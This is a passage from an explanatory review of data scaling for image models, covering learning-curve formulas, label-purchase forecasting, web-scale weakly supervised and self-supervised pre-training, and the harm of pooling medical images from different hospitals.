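Here g is again the error from guessing. With r = 0 this is the usual power law with a floor. With r above zero, the curve levels off near g at small sizes, so the early results distort the fit less. In a test on simulated data, 20% of the labels were randomly wrong, so the true floor was 20%. The usual formula recovered the right curve only without the smaller training sets, while the new one recovered it with or without them. With the usual formula, it is therefore better to leave out points near the guessing level.

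The new formula gave the best forecasts in more than 70% of 72 image tasks. For translation, the researchers fitted each formula to results from up to 256 million sentence pairs and predicted the loss at 512 million. The pure power law was off by roughly 17 to 26%, the power law with a floor by 1 to 6%, and the new formula by 1 to 3%.

These tests have two limits for someone buying labels. The team fitted the first half of each curve and predicted the second, so the longest forecast covered only one doubling. In the image tasks, n counted every image shown to the network, including repeats, which cost nothing to label. The researchers found that repeated images worked about as well as new ones until performance peaked.

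### From a forecast to an order for images

A buyer needs to use the error curve in reverse, to estimate how many images will reach a target. Mahmood and colleagues simulated this decision for classification, object detection and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). They compared the power law with three other formulas: a logarithm, an algebraic root and an arctangent, which rises and then flattens towards a ceiling.

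A power law fitted to 10% of ImageNet typically missed the accuracy at larger sizes by 24 percentage points, while an arctangent missed by only 3. With half of ImageNet, the errors fell to 5 points and less than 1 point, respectively. But the arctangent could still greatly overestimate how much data a target required. Reaching 67% accuracy takes about 900,000 images, and the arctangent fitted to 10% of the data gave an estimate of about 4.5 million in the first round. If a curve flattens slightly too early, a target just below its ceiling appears to need far more images than it does.

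The other three formulas usually estimated too few images. Buying in rounds reduces this problem, because the buyer can refit the curve after each purchase. On ImageNet, a buyer who followed the power law for a single round could end up with as little as 43% of the images needed. After three rounds the worst case was 77%, and after five it was 85%.

To close the remaining gap, Mahmood and colleagues aimed slightly above the real target. They chose the margin on CIFAR-10, raising it until the simulated purchases were large enough for every target, and then used the same margin on the other datasets. With five rounds and this margin, the three optimistic formulas led to purchases of between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum. With only one round, the margin could lead to buying far too many images. In a task that maps street scenes from above, it raised the purchase based on the power law from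 58% of the images needed to almost 25 times as many.

A team that can buy data only once can fit several formulas and use the smallest and largest estimates as a range. With eight formulas, the range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time for image classification. But the ranges can be too wide to help set a budget. For 3D object detection, they ran from about half the requirement to more than 30 times as much.

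These simulations used the same model throughout and took scores from straight lines drawn between measured points. Real teams often change their model between rounds, which makes the earlier points on the curve less useful.

### Forecasts from a few medical images

Medical teams often start with far smaller samples, since a specialist has to label each scan. *How much data is needed* (2015) was an early attempt to predict how many images a model would need to sort CT scans by body region. The researchers measured accuracy with training sets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 images, then fitted a curve to the results, giving the larger sets more weight because their results varied less.

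Pre-trained models may make small samples more informative. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) examines chest X-rays using a model already trained on a broad collection of images. It measures performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it. The researchers fitted power laws to results from small training sets and found that the slope at about 50 examples correlated strongly with the level at which performance later flattened.

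The paper concludes that such fits reliably predict performance at larger scales, but a correlation alone doesn't establish that. If every forecast were five points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. A hospital that has to reach a fixed standard needs to know how far the forecasts are from the actual results.

*A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) gives a range of likely accuracies for each training set size. On six tasks with X-ray, ultrasound and CT images, its central forecasts were about as accurate as those of ordinary curve fitting, so its advantage was the range. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of planning methods, reports that extrapolation from pilot data varies in accuracy. It cites better results when researchers added similar outside data to the pilot sample.

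A team can also use a pilot curve to decide against starting a project. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a planning tool for projects in which the model helps choose the next images to label. The tool fits a curve with a maximum accuracy and estimates whether the clinical target is feasible, what the labels would cost, and how much these estimates would change with a different target. A target above the fitted maximum would count as unreachable at any budget. The maximum accuracy is 100% minus the error floor, so it is just as hard to estimate from a small pilot.

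### Formulas with bends and repeated images

Two papers from 2026 try to forecast curves that the older formulas cannot describe. One of them, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* by Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, allows the curve to bend several times and even to rise. Its formula also accounts for the number of training steps, network size and settings such as the learning rate. The formula gave the best forecast on 61% of 23 image tasks, and a simplified version of it came second, with the best forecast on 22%. On the ImageNet task in which data, training time and network size all varied, the full formula's typical error was about 2%, compared with about 25% for an earlier published formula that accounts for repeated data.

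Even with the extra flexibility and perfect measurements, a fitted curve cannot predict a bend that is far from the measured points. Caballero and colleagues studied a task in which a network sees 40 on-off inputs and must report whether an odd number of four particular inputs are on. Networks make no visible progress for several hundred training steps and then improve. The researchers generated noise-free points from a fitted curve of this kind and tried to recover the rest of the curve. They could predict past a bend only if the fitted points came close enough to it. An engineer whose curve looks straight so far therefore cannot tell from the points alone that a distant bend is coming.

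In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of different images but fixed the total number of image presentations, so networks trained on smaller collections saw each image more often. The networks learned without labels, by matching the output of a slowly changing copy of themselves on altered views of the same image. Hestness and colleagues, by contrast, looked for the best network at each data size without fixing the amount of training.

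With 200 million image presentations, training on a random 1.5% of a collection of 51 million satellite images gave 92.2% average accuracy on later classification tasks, compared with 89.1% for the full collection. On ImageNet, by contrast, halving the collection lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points at 100 million presentations. Satellite collections contain many near-identical views of the same places, which may explain part of the difference, but the experiment did not isolate the cause, and each configuration had only one training run.

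None of the older formulas in the comparison could represent a smaller collection beating a larger one at the same budget. Barseghyan and colleagues added a penalty that depends on both the number of different images and the number of repeats:

accuracy = L − A / C^α − D × [log(1 + U)]^β × [log(1 + R)]^γ

C is the number of presentations, U the number of different images seen, and R the average number of times each appears. The other letters are fitted constants. After fitting on runs of up to 50 million presentations, they predicted runs of up to 400 million. The new formula gave the most accurate predictions for the satellite collection above, a second satellite collection, and video frames from head-mounted cameras.

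The formula forecast poorly on ImageNet. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points within the fitted range, the lowest of the four formulas, but by 9.5 points at larger budgets, the highest. The four formulas' ranking by forecast accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by fit. This supports the advice of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues to test a formula on larger runs held out from the fitting before trusting it.

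### Every subset has the same source and the same labels

Shuffling makes these experiments fair, but it also limits what a buyer can learn from them. Each larger subset adds photographs from the same collection, taken by similar cameras and labelled under the same instructions. In a real project, the next 100,000 images may come from another city, another hospital or a cheaper supplier. A curve from shuffled subsets applies to those images only if they resemble the ones used to produce it.

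The subsets also keep nearly the same mix of categories. If a classifier confuses cats with dogs but rarely mistakes a ship, extra photographs of cats may be worth more than extra photographs of ships, and an ordinary curve averages the two. Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj (2024), in *How much data do you need?*, changed the mix on purpose. They built training sets from CIFAR-10 with totals from 5,000 to 45,000 images and, at each total, 30 different divisions among the ten categories. In the usual formulas they replaced n with a weighted sum,

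w₁ × n₁ + w₂ × n₂ + … + w₁₀ × n₁₀

where n₁ to n₁₀ are the numbers of images in each category. The fitted weights estimate how much an image from each category contributes to overall accuracy. The price is many more training runs, since a single shuffled subset at each size can't separate the categories.

Wrong labels limit these experiments in a similar way. If 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, about 5% are wrong in every large random subset and in a test set drawn from the same collection. The experiment can then show how error falls with more labels of that quality, but not how far it would fall if the same money went to correcting the existing labels. A classifier that named every object correctly would still score about 5% error on such a test, and the curve alone would not show whether that error came from the photographs, the network or the labels.

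## Very large training runs on images that people did not label

The experiments on subsets of ImageNet stop at 1.28 million images. Labelling a hundred times as many by hand would be very expensive. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) estimates that asking people whether each of a million images belongs to each of 1,000 categories would cost $10 million at one cent per question. Researchers at a few large technology companies have instead trained networks on photographs with labels collected by software, and later on photographs with no labels.

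Most of these experiments have two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the cheap labels. The researchers then adapt it to a task with images that people labelled. They either fine-tune it, which means training the whole network further on the new task, or freeze it and train only a simple classifier on its outputs. They compare the error on the new task with the number of pre-training images. Because the pre-training and test images come from different sources, the result is not strictly a learning curve, and an exponent measured on subsets of ImageNet may not apply.

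### Where weak labels come from

Weak labels are labels that software takes from web text, hashtags or user behaviour. They cost almost nothing per image, but many are wrong.

Sun and colleagues used Google's JFT-300M, which has 300 million images in 18,291 categories. A program assigned the labels from a mixture of web signals, links between pages and feedback from users. Gupta (2017) explains in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that this produced over a billion labels, and a second program kept the 375 million that seemed most likely to be correct. About 20% of those were still wrong. For example, the program confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Nobody could estimate how many correct labels were missing, because no one had listed everything in the images.

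JFT-300M's categories also varied widely in size. It had more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and about 2,000 categories had fewer than 20 images each.

Hashtags have similar problems. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) gives the examples of #cat, which describes what is in a picture, and #repost, which does not. People also leave out most of the tags that would fit, and a few tags are far more common than the rest.

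A network can still learn from such labels if the mistakes are scattered. Suppose 20% of tortoise photographs carry a wrong label, spread over many other categories. "Tortoise" is still by far the most common label for these pictures, so it is still the network's best prediction. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If most pictures of tortoise-shell glasses are labelled "tortoise", the network will learn to give them that label, and more images labelled the same way will not correct the error.

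### 300 million images at Google

Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M. Four passes over the images took two months on 50 GPUs. They then adapted the network to several tasks with hand-made labels. One was object detection, in which the model draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and names it. COCO and PASCAL VOC are two standard sets of everyday photographs for this task. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

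| Task | ImageNet only | JFT-300M only | ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, COCO | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Detection, PASCAL VOC | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating body joints, COCO | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

Pre-training on JFT-300M, which has more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet, raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet itself from 77.5% to 79.2%. The error fell from 22.5% to 20.8%, a relative reduction of about 8%. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.309 on ImageNet, which implies that the same reduction would take only (22.5/20.8)^(1/0.309) = 1.29 times the original data, or some 370,000 more hand-labelled photographs. A formula with a high error floor would give several times that number, but still far fewer than 300 million. A weakly labelled image from a general collection therefore reduced the error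 on this task much less than another ImageNet image would have.

The gain was larger on PASCAL VOC detection, where the score rose by five points. That task has only about 16,500 training images, and pre-training helps more when a task has few labels of its own.

Sun and colleagues also pre-trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of images grew by the same factor, with no plateau at 300 million. On their COCO validation images, the score was 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million.

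The number of categories mattered little. The score was 31.2 with 30 million images limited to categories that match ImageNet's, and 31.9 with 30 million images from all 18,291 categories. Network size mattered more. Pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the COCO score by 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one.

Much of the gain from the larger subsets may come from longer training. Each network made four passes through its subset, so ten times the images also meant ten times the computation. With all 300 million images, the COCO score was 35.0 after 1.3 passes, 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after 4, a gain of about 1.1 points for each doubling of training. The 30-million-image network got as much training as 0.4 passes through the full set, and extending the trend back to that point gives a score of about 33. On this rough estimate, only about one of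 the five points gained between 30 and 300 million images came from having more distinct images.

A comparison with ImageNet supports the same conclusion. Clean labels and repetition made up for having far fewer photographs. After 150 passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the network scored 34.5, better than after four passes over 30 million JFT images, although the total number of images shown was of the same order (180 million and 120 million).

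### A logarithm or a power law?

Gupta calls the relationship logarithmic. That means that multiplying the data by ten always adds the same number of points, rather than removing the same proportion of the error as in a power law. Over a short range, the two formulas can be almost identical. For an exponent b and a starting size n₀,

(n/n₀)^(−b) ≈ 1 − b × ln(n/n₀)

when b × ln(n/n₀) is small. The right-hand side is a logarithm.

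The COCO scores show how close a power law and a logarithm can be. The error here is 100 minus the score, which is a simplification because a detection score is not an error rate. A power law through errors of 68.1 at 30 million images and 63.2 at 300 million has an exponent of only 0.032. The table compares it with a logarithm through the same two points, and with a power law that has an error floor of 40, which limits the score to 60.

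| Pre-training images | Logarithm | Power law | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| 100 million | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.3 | 40.8 |
| 300 billion | 51.5 | 49.5 | 46.9 |

The three predictions differ by at most about 0.4 points between 10 and 300 million images, so four measurements, each from a single long run, are not enough to choose between them. Sun and colleagues plotted the score on a linear axis and the amount of data on a logarithmic one, and any of these curves looks straight on such a plot. Hestness and colleagues used logarithmic axes for both and measured error on the task the network was trained for, so the two findings are compatible.

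The logarithmic trend cannot continue forever, because a gain of 4.9 points for every tenfold increase in data would eventually take the score above 100. Experiments over a wider range of dataset sizes are needed to find where the curve flattens.

### Hashtags and 3.5 billion photographs

*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) extended the range of training set sizes to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs. The Facebook team chose a list of hashtags, downloaded images that carried at least one of them, merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and trained networks to predict the tags.

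A network pre-trained on 940 million Instagram images and fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 84.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone, a relative reduction of 23% in the error rate. A network with about four times as many parameters reached 85.4%. Larger networks brought no meaningful improvement without the Instagram images, so the extra data was useful partly because it made larger networks worth training.

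Between 3.5 million and 3.5 billion training images, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, and more steeply for larger networks. But the curves flattened somewhat between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images. A ceiling on accuracy could explain this on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but the same flattening appeared on harder versions of the test with 5,000 and 9,000 categories, where no ceiling was apparent.

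The choice of hashtags mattered as much as the number of images, because hashtags matched to one task helped on that task but hurt on broader ones. When the researchers trained only a final classifier on frozen networks, 940 million images with about 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet's categories gave 83.3% accuracy, while almost four times as many images with 17,000 general hashtags gave 83.6%. On the 9,000-category test, the 17,000 hashtags were ahead by about 7 points.

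Training more often on images with rare hashtags also raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, without adding any photographs.

To test the effect of wrong labels, the team replaced some of the hashtags on a billion images with random ones. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about 2 points. This suggests that random mistakes do limited harm, but the test does not show whether a network would tolerate systematic ones.

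More photographs did not help with every task. On COCO detection, the smallest network gained little from Instagram pre-training and sometimes did worse, although larger networks improved. In locating body joints, a network pre-trained on a billion Instagram images scored 65.3, compared with 67.0 for one pre-trained on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues, however, had found that pre-training on JFT-300M raised the score for body joints. The two teams used different networks, labels and training settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that learning to predict hashtags may make a network better at naming objects but worse at locating them.

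### Three billion images and networks too small to use them

In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of data, network size and training time more clearly. They used JFT-3B, a larger successor to JFT-300M with nearly 3 billion images, which a partly automatic process had labelled with about 30,000 categories. They pre-trained vision transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters, varying the amount of data and the training time. In one test, they froze the network and trained a classifier on only ten ImageNet photographs per category.

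The table shows the lowest top-1 error that four of the networks reached on this test.

| Parameters in the network | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 48.4% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| 22 million | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| 86 million | 28.6% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| 303 million | 27.8% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

The smallest network gained almost nothing from a hundred times as many images. The largest of the four networks could not get below about 27% error with 30 million images but reached about 19% with a billion or more. With only 30 million images, replacing the 86-million-parameter network with the 303-million-parameter one also helped little. An engineer who varied only the data or only the network could wrongly conclude that scale had stopped helping.

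These results also help answer the question that the COCO scores left open. For the 303-million-parameter network, the first tenfold increase in data lowered the error by 7.3 points and the second by 2. If the error fell logarithmically, both drops would have been the same number of points, and under a pure power law they would have been the same percentage, but they were 26% and 10%. A power law with a floor of about 17.7% error fits all three points. That floor is at least partly due to the size of the network, since the largest network in the study reached an error of about 15% on the same test.

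Training time matters as well. The next table shows the error of the 303-million-parameter network after equal amounts of training.

| Total images shown, with repeats | 30 million different images | 300 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30.7% | 28.6% | 28.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 27.8% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| 16 billion | 32.8% | 21.3% | 18.5% |

After 1.6 billion image presentations, training on 3 billion images was no better than training on 300 million. The larger set helped only with much longer training. On the smallest set, 16 billion presentations meant more than 500 passes, and by then the error had risen again. A larger collection is therefore useful mainly to a team that can train on it for long enough.

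When Zhai and colleagues switched from JFT-300M to JFT-3B, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 1 point. The gain appeared before the network had seen as many images as JFT-300M contains, so repetition in the smaller set can't fully explain it, and something about JFT-3B other than its size must also have helped.

The largest network, pre-trained on all of JFT-3B, reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. On a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, it scored 90.81%, only slightly ahead of an older network's 90.72%. The researchers took this as a sign that the test was close to saturation. On ObjectNet, a harder test of everyday objects, the network was almost 12 points ahead of an earlier Google network pre-trained on JFT-300M.

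### Gains that do not carry over to other tasks

Teams usually pre-train a network hoping to use it for many purposes. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) tested whether better pre-training keeps improving performance on other tasks. They collected results from more than 4,800 networks that Google researchers had pre-trained on JFT-300M or a 14-million-image version of ImageNet, and compared pre-training accuracy with accuracy on more than 20 other image tasks.

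On most tasks, accuracy rose with pre-training accuracy and then levelled off well below 100%. They described the pattern with

task error = k × (pre-training error)^α + floor

where k, α and the floor are fitted separately for each task. Take made-up values of k = 0.5, α = 1 and a floor of 10%. Halving the pre-training error from 40% to 20% lowers the task error from 30% to 20%. Halving it again lowers the task error only to 15%, and perfect pre-training would still leave 10%.

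The fitted floors depend partly on how well the pre-training matches the task. They changed when the researchers used a different pre-training set or more labelled examples of the new task. Ambiguous test images could also account for part of a floor, but they can't explain these changes because their ambiguity would stay the same in both cases.

Since the 4,800 networks differed in many ways, Abnar and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They pre-trained networks of four sizes on 2% to 100% of JFT-300M, making 7, 14 or 21 passes through the data. More data, larger networks and longer training all moved the results along the same curve. Performance levelled off early on two tasks, recognising tissue types in microscope images of the bowel and naming land use in aerial photographs. It improved for longer on recognising car models.

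Further tests suggest the reason is that the network's later layers had learned distinctions that were useful for web photographs but not for tissue. Training on more web photographs would mostly refine those distinctions. A network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, while later layers respond to details of the categories it was trained on. On the tissue images, a classifier that used the fifth or sixth layer did better than one that used the last.

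These results come from tests with few labelled examples per category, where pre-training matters most. Many of the collected networks had also been tuned to do well on ImageNet, which may have hurt their results on other tasks. Still, a hospital or mapping agency cannot assume that a model with a better ImageNet score will do better on its own images.

### One hundred billion images with text

By 2025, researchers often used the text around web images in place of a fixed list of labels. The network learns to give a high score to an image paired with its own text and a low score to an image paired with text from a different image. It can then classify a photograph without further training by choosing the category name that scores highest with it, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

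Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs at Google, ten times the largest set reported until then. They trained networks on the full set and on random subsets of 1 and 10 billion pairs. Unlike in the subset experiments of Sun and colleagues, every network got the same amount of training. Each saw 100 billion pairs in total, which meant 100 passes over the smallest subset and one over the full set.

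The table gives error rates for the largest network.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the right caption for a COCO photograph | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Bird species, ten examples each | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Where a Dollar Street photograph was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

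Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the standard tests as a group, although some scores, such as the one for bird species, improved. The improvement was significant on the tests of geographic and cultural variety, which include Dollar Street and GeoDE, two collections of photographs of everyday objects from many parts of the world.

The extra pairs also helped most with languages that are rare online. Telugu made up 0.036% of the data, so a set of 10 billion pairs had about 3.6 million in Telugu and the full set had about 36 million. English made up 35%, so even the smallest set had hundreds of millions of English pairs. This fits Hutter's account, in which error comes from rare cases.

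Changing the mix of data can achieve some of the same effect. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of each of seven rare languages to 1%, results improved greatly in those languages and fell slightly in common ones. Filters that keep only the best-matched pairs improved results on standard tests but reduced cultural variety.

More data with the same imbalance did not remove gender bias. The largest network matched random ImageNet pictures with "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time when trained on 10 billion pairs and 87% when trained on 100 billion. The larger set also brought no consistent gain when the team used the networks as the visual part of a system that answers questions about images.

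### Training without any labels

Self-supervised learning needs no labels or text in pre-training because the network learns to predict one part or view of an image from another. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a network with 7 billion parameters this way in *DINOv3* (2025). They used software to select 1.7 billion images covering a wide variety of subjects from about 17 billion on Instagram, then added other images related to common tasks.

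The results also depend on which images are used. In shorter test runs, a network trained on the selected mixture recognised 87.0% of plants and animals in a wildlife test, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw collection. Each run used only about 820 million images, so neither network came close to running out of new ones.

The finished models named objects about as well as models trained on image-text pairs and outlined them much better. At about 300 million parameters, DINOv3 scored 90.2% on ImageNet with corrected labels, and SigLIP 2, a Google model trained with text, scored 90.1%. On ADE20k, a segmentation test, DINOv3 scored 54.9 and SigLIP 2 scored 43.6. The smaller DINOv3 network had learned from the 7-billion-parameter one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training images.

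Longer training also made segmentation worse, even as accuracy on ImageNet kept rising. The decline began after about 200,000 training steps, and for the largest network, segmentation fell below its early level. The network was representing less accurately which parts of an image resembled each other. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this by adding a training goal that keeps the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

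### Satellite images

Satellites produce huge numbers of photographs with few labels, so their images suit self-supervised learning. Siméoni and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter network on 493 million satellite images. *DINO Soars* (2026) reports that it did not match the version trained on web photographs on GEO-Bench, a set of twelve classification and segmentation tasks for images of the Earth. Training on images from the right domain therefore does not guarantee a better model. The comparison does not show that web photographs are better for this purpose, because the satellite network had fewer images and a much shorter first stage of training, 100,000 steps instead of a million.

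Estimates of how models trained on satellite images improve with more data are still weak. The exponent of 0.03 in *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* was fitted to three of six training runs. The researchers left out the other three, which got stuck at a high loss. With all six, the power law explained only 18% of the variation, compared with 94% for the chosen three. The paper also gives the largest training set as 100,000 images in one place and 1 million in another. It measures pre-training loss, so the exponent may not describe how well the model would do at a task such as mapping buildings.

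When a satellite collection is as repetitive as the one Barseghyan and colleagues used, adding new regions, seasons or sensor types may help more than adding pictures of places it already covers.

### Private data, few repeated runs and unequal training

Outside researchers cannot check most of these results directly. Google has not released JFT-300M, JFT-3B or the 100 billion image-text pairs. The Instagram photographs were public, but Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that others could not find out exactly which ones they had used. Zhai and colleagues repeated part of their study on 1 to 13 million images from the public version of ImageNet and found a similar pattern, which supports the general shape of the curve but not the gains beyond a billion images.

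Researchers also rarely repeat a run, because training is expensive. Mahajan and colleagues repeated one using a different random sample of a billion images, and the two accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points. This suggests that the random choice of images has little effect, but it doesn't test the effect of training settings, which can matter more. Sun and colleagues based their settings on experience with a million images, and they believed that their results therefore underestimated the value of the data.

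The amount of training affects how much a larger dataset appears to help. If training grows with the data, as it did for Sun and colleagues and for Mahajan and colleagues, some of the apparent benefit of more data comes from the extra computation. With a fixed amount of training, a run may end before the benefit of a larger dataset appears. Wang and colleagues made only a single pass over their 100 billion pairs. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, the gap between 300 million and 3 billion images appeared only after several passes over the smaller set, so longer training might also have widened the gap between 10 and 100 billion pairs.

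## Cases where added data did little or did harm

Teams that run out of their own examples often have to add different ones, from another hospital, another camera or the open web. Error curves measured on random subsets of one dataset do not cover that case. A difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is tested on, called distribution shift, can make the model worse as its training set grows. Double descent is a separate problem and can occur even when every example comes from one source.

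### How a second hospital can teach a false cue

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies another 1,000, with only 20 from patients with pneumonia. The hospitals use different scanners, so their images differ slightly in contrast and sharpness.

In the combined set, 11% of the X-rays show pneumonia, but the rate is 20% for hospital A's scanner and 2% for hospital B's. A network that recognises the scanner can therefore predict better than one that uses only the average. The scanner may also be easier to recognise than a faint shadow on a lung. Training strengthens any cue that improves predictions on the training images, so the network learns to use both the scanner and the shadow. When the lung is unclear, it relies on the scanner, so it misses more of the sick patients at hospital B and raises more false alarms at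 hospital A. A network trained on one hospital alone could not learn this cue, because all its images would come from the same scanner.

This kind of link between scanner and disease is called a spurious correlation. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often it does harm, using four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays, each from a different hospital source. For each comparison, they trained a network on one collection to detect one condition, trained it again with a second collection added, and scored both versions on held-out images from both sources. They made 108 comparisons, covering six pairs of collections in both orders and nine labels.

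The score was worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals). Average accuracy can be high even when the network misses most of the sick patients at one hospital, because they make up a small share of the images.

Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. In 37 of these, accuracy rose for groups where the hospital cue predicts the correct label and fell for groups where it predicts the wrong one, which is strong evidence that the networks were using the cue. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, the share of comparisons with lower worst-group accuracy rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of a second hospital came from having more images.

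The effect also depended on the disease. Extra data almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but usually made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so the network gains more from using the hospital cue. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added collection had a lower share of sick patients than the original one.

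The hospital cue is hard to remove from the images. A network shown only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an X-ray could tell which pair of collections it came from 99.6% of the time.

These results come from networks that were poor detectors to begin with; median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. Accuracy within a group also depends on the threshold at which the network reports a disease, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the fall. Compton and colleagues used one network design and note that a larger one might make better use of the extra images.

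They also cite earlier work in which training on two hospitals improved average accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The two findings are compatible, because the false cue is useful on a test set that mixes the hospitals in the same way as the training data. In the example above, a model that recognised only the scanner would have an AUC of 0.73 on the combined images but 0.5, no better than chance, within either hospital.

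### Balancing the sources

One remedy is to give both hospitals the same disease rate in the training data. Hospital B has 20 sick patients, so it would have to drop 900 of its 980 healthy X-rays to reach 20%. Knowing which scanner took an X-ray would then no longer help predict the disease, but the training set would shrink to about half its size.

Balancing beat simple pooling in 45 of the 47 comparisons where the second collection did harm, and in 33 of those it also beat training on one hospital. It lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second collection had helped, probably because it threw away useful images. Balancing is therefore worth testing when disease rates differ greatly, but it should not be applied automatically.

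An image's source and diagnosis are most closely linked when an outside collection contains only abnormal cases. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) added abnormal cases from two public collections, one of scanned film and one of digital images from China, to 5,997 breast screening exams from a Canadian province, only 149 of them suspicious. On held-out Canadian exams, AUC fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, and was lowest with both collections added. A model could also identify the source of an exam almost perfectly, although the team had processed all the images the same way.

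The test set had only about 30 suspicious exams, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The team trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network. Training the whole network might have made better use of the new cases or strengthened the false cue.

A larger model does not reliably fix problems in the data. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, point out that when each label occurs only in certain sources, it is impossible to tell from the data whether a prediction reflects the biology or the source. Changing the model alone cannot resolve this. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several network designs on X-rays from outside their training collection. The drop in performance depended more on which collections were used for training and testing than on the network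 design.

Pooling images without their labels may be safer. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers pre-trained networks on unlabelled X-rays from two collections, then trained a pneumonia classifier on labels from one source. Multi-source pre-training raised AUC on a third collection by about 0.095. This may be partly because pre-training includes no diagnoses that the network could link to a scanner.

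### When outside data are worth adding

Outside data can hurt without any false cue, simply because they describe a different population. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how common a condition is among its patients. The true rate is 50%, and the rate at other hospitals differs by δ. With n₁ of its own records and n₂ from outside, the average squared error of the pooled estimate is roughly

0.25/(n₁ + n₂) + (n₂/(n₁ + n₂))² × δ²

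Adding records reduces the error due to chance, but the error from differences between hospitals grows with the share of records from outside hospitals.

| Own records | Outside records | Difference δ | Typical error, own records only | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 3 points | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 900 | 10 points | 5.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 3 points | 0.5 points | 2.7 points |

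Outside records that differ by 3 points help the small hospital and harm the large one. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes the same trade-off for classifiers and proposes a criterion for when to merge two datasets. Similarly, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found that training on several institutions' data brought only modest gains over training on a complete local dataset. The benefit was clearest where local data were limited.

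Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied how to choose among possible sources of extra data. They used records from 12 American intensive care units to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 training records per hospital. The records were tables of measurements over time, not images. Adding one hospital's records to another's changed AUC by anything from a small loss to a sizeable gain. Records from one hospital raised AUC by 0.08 when added at one unit and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

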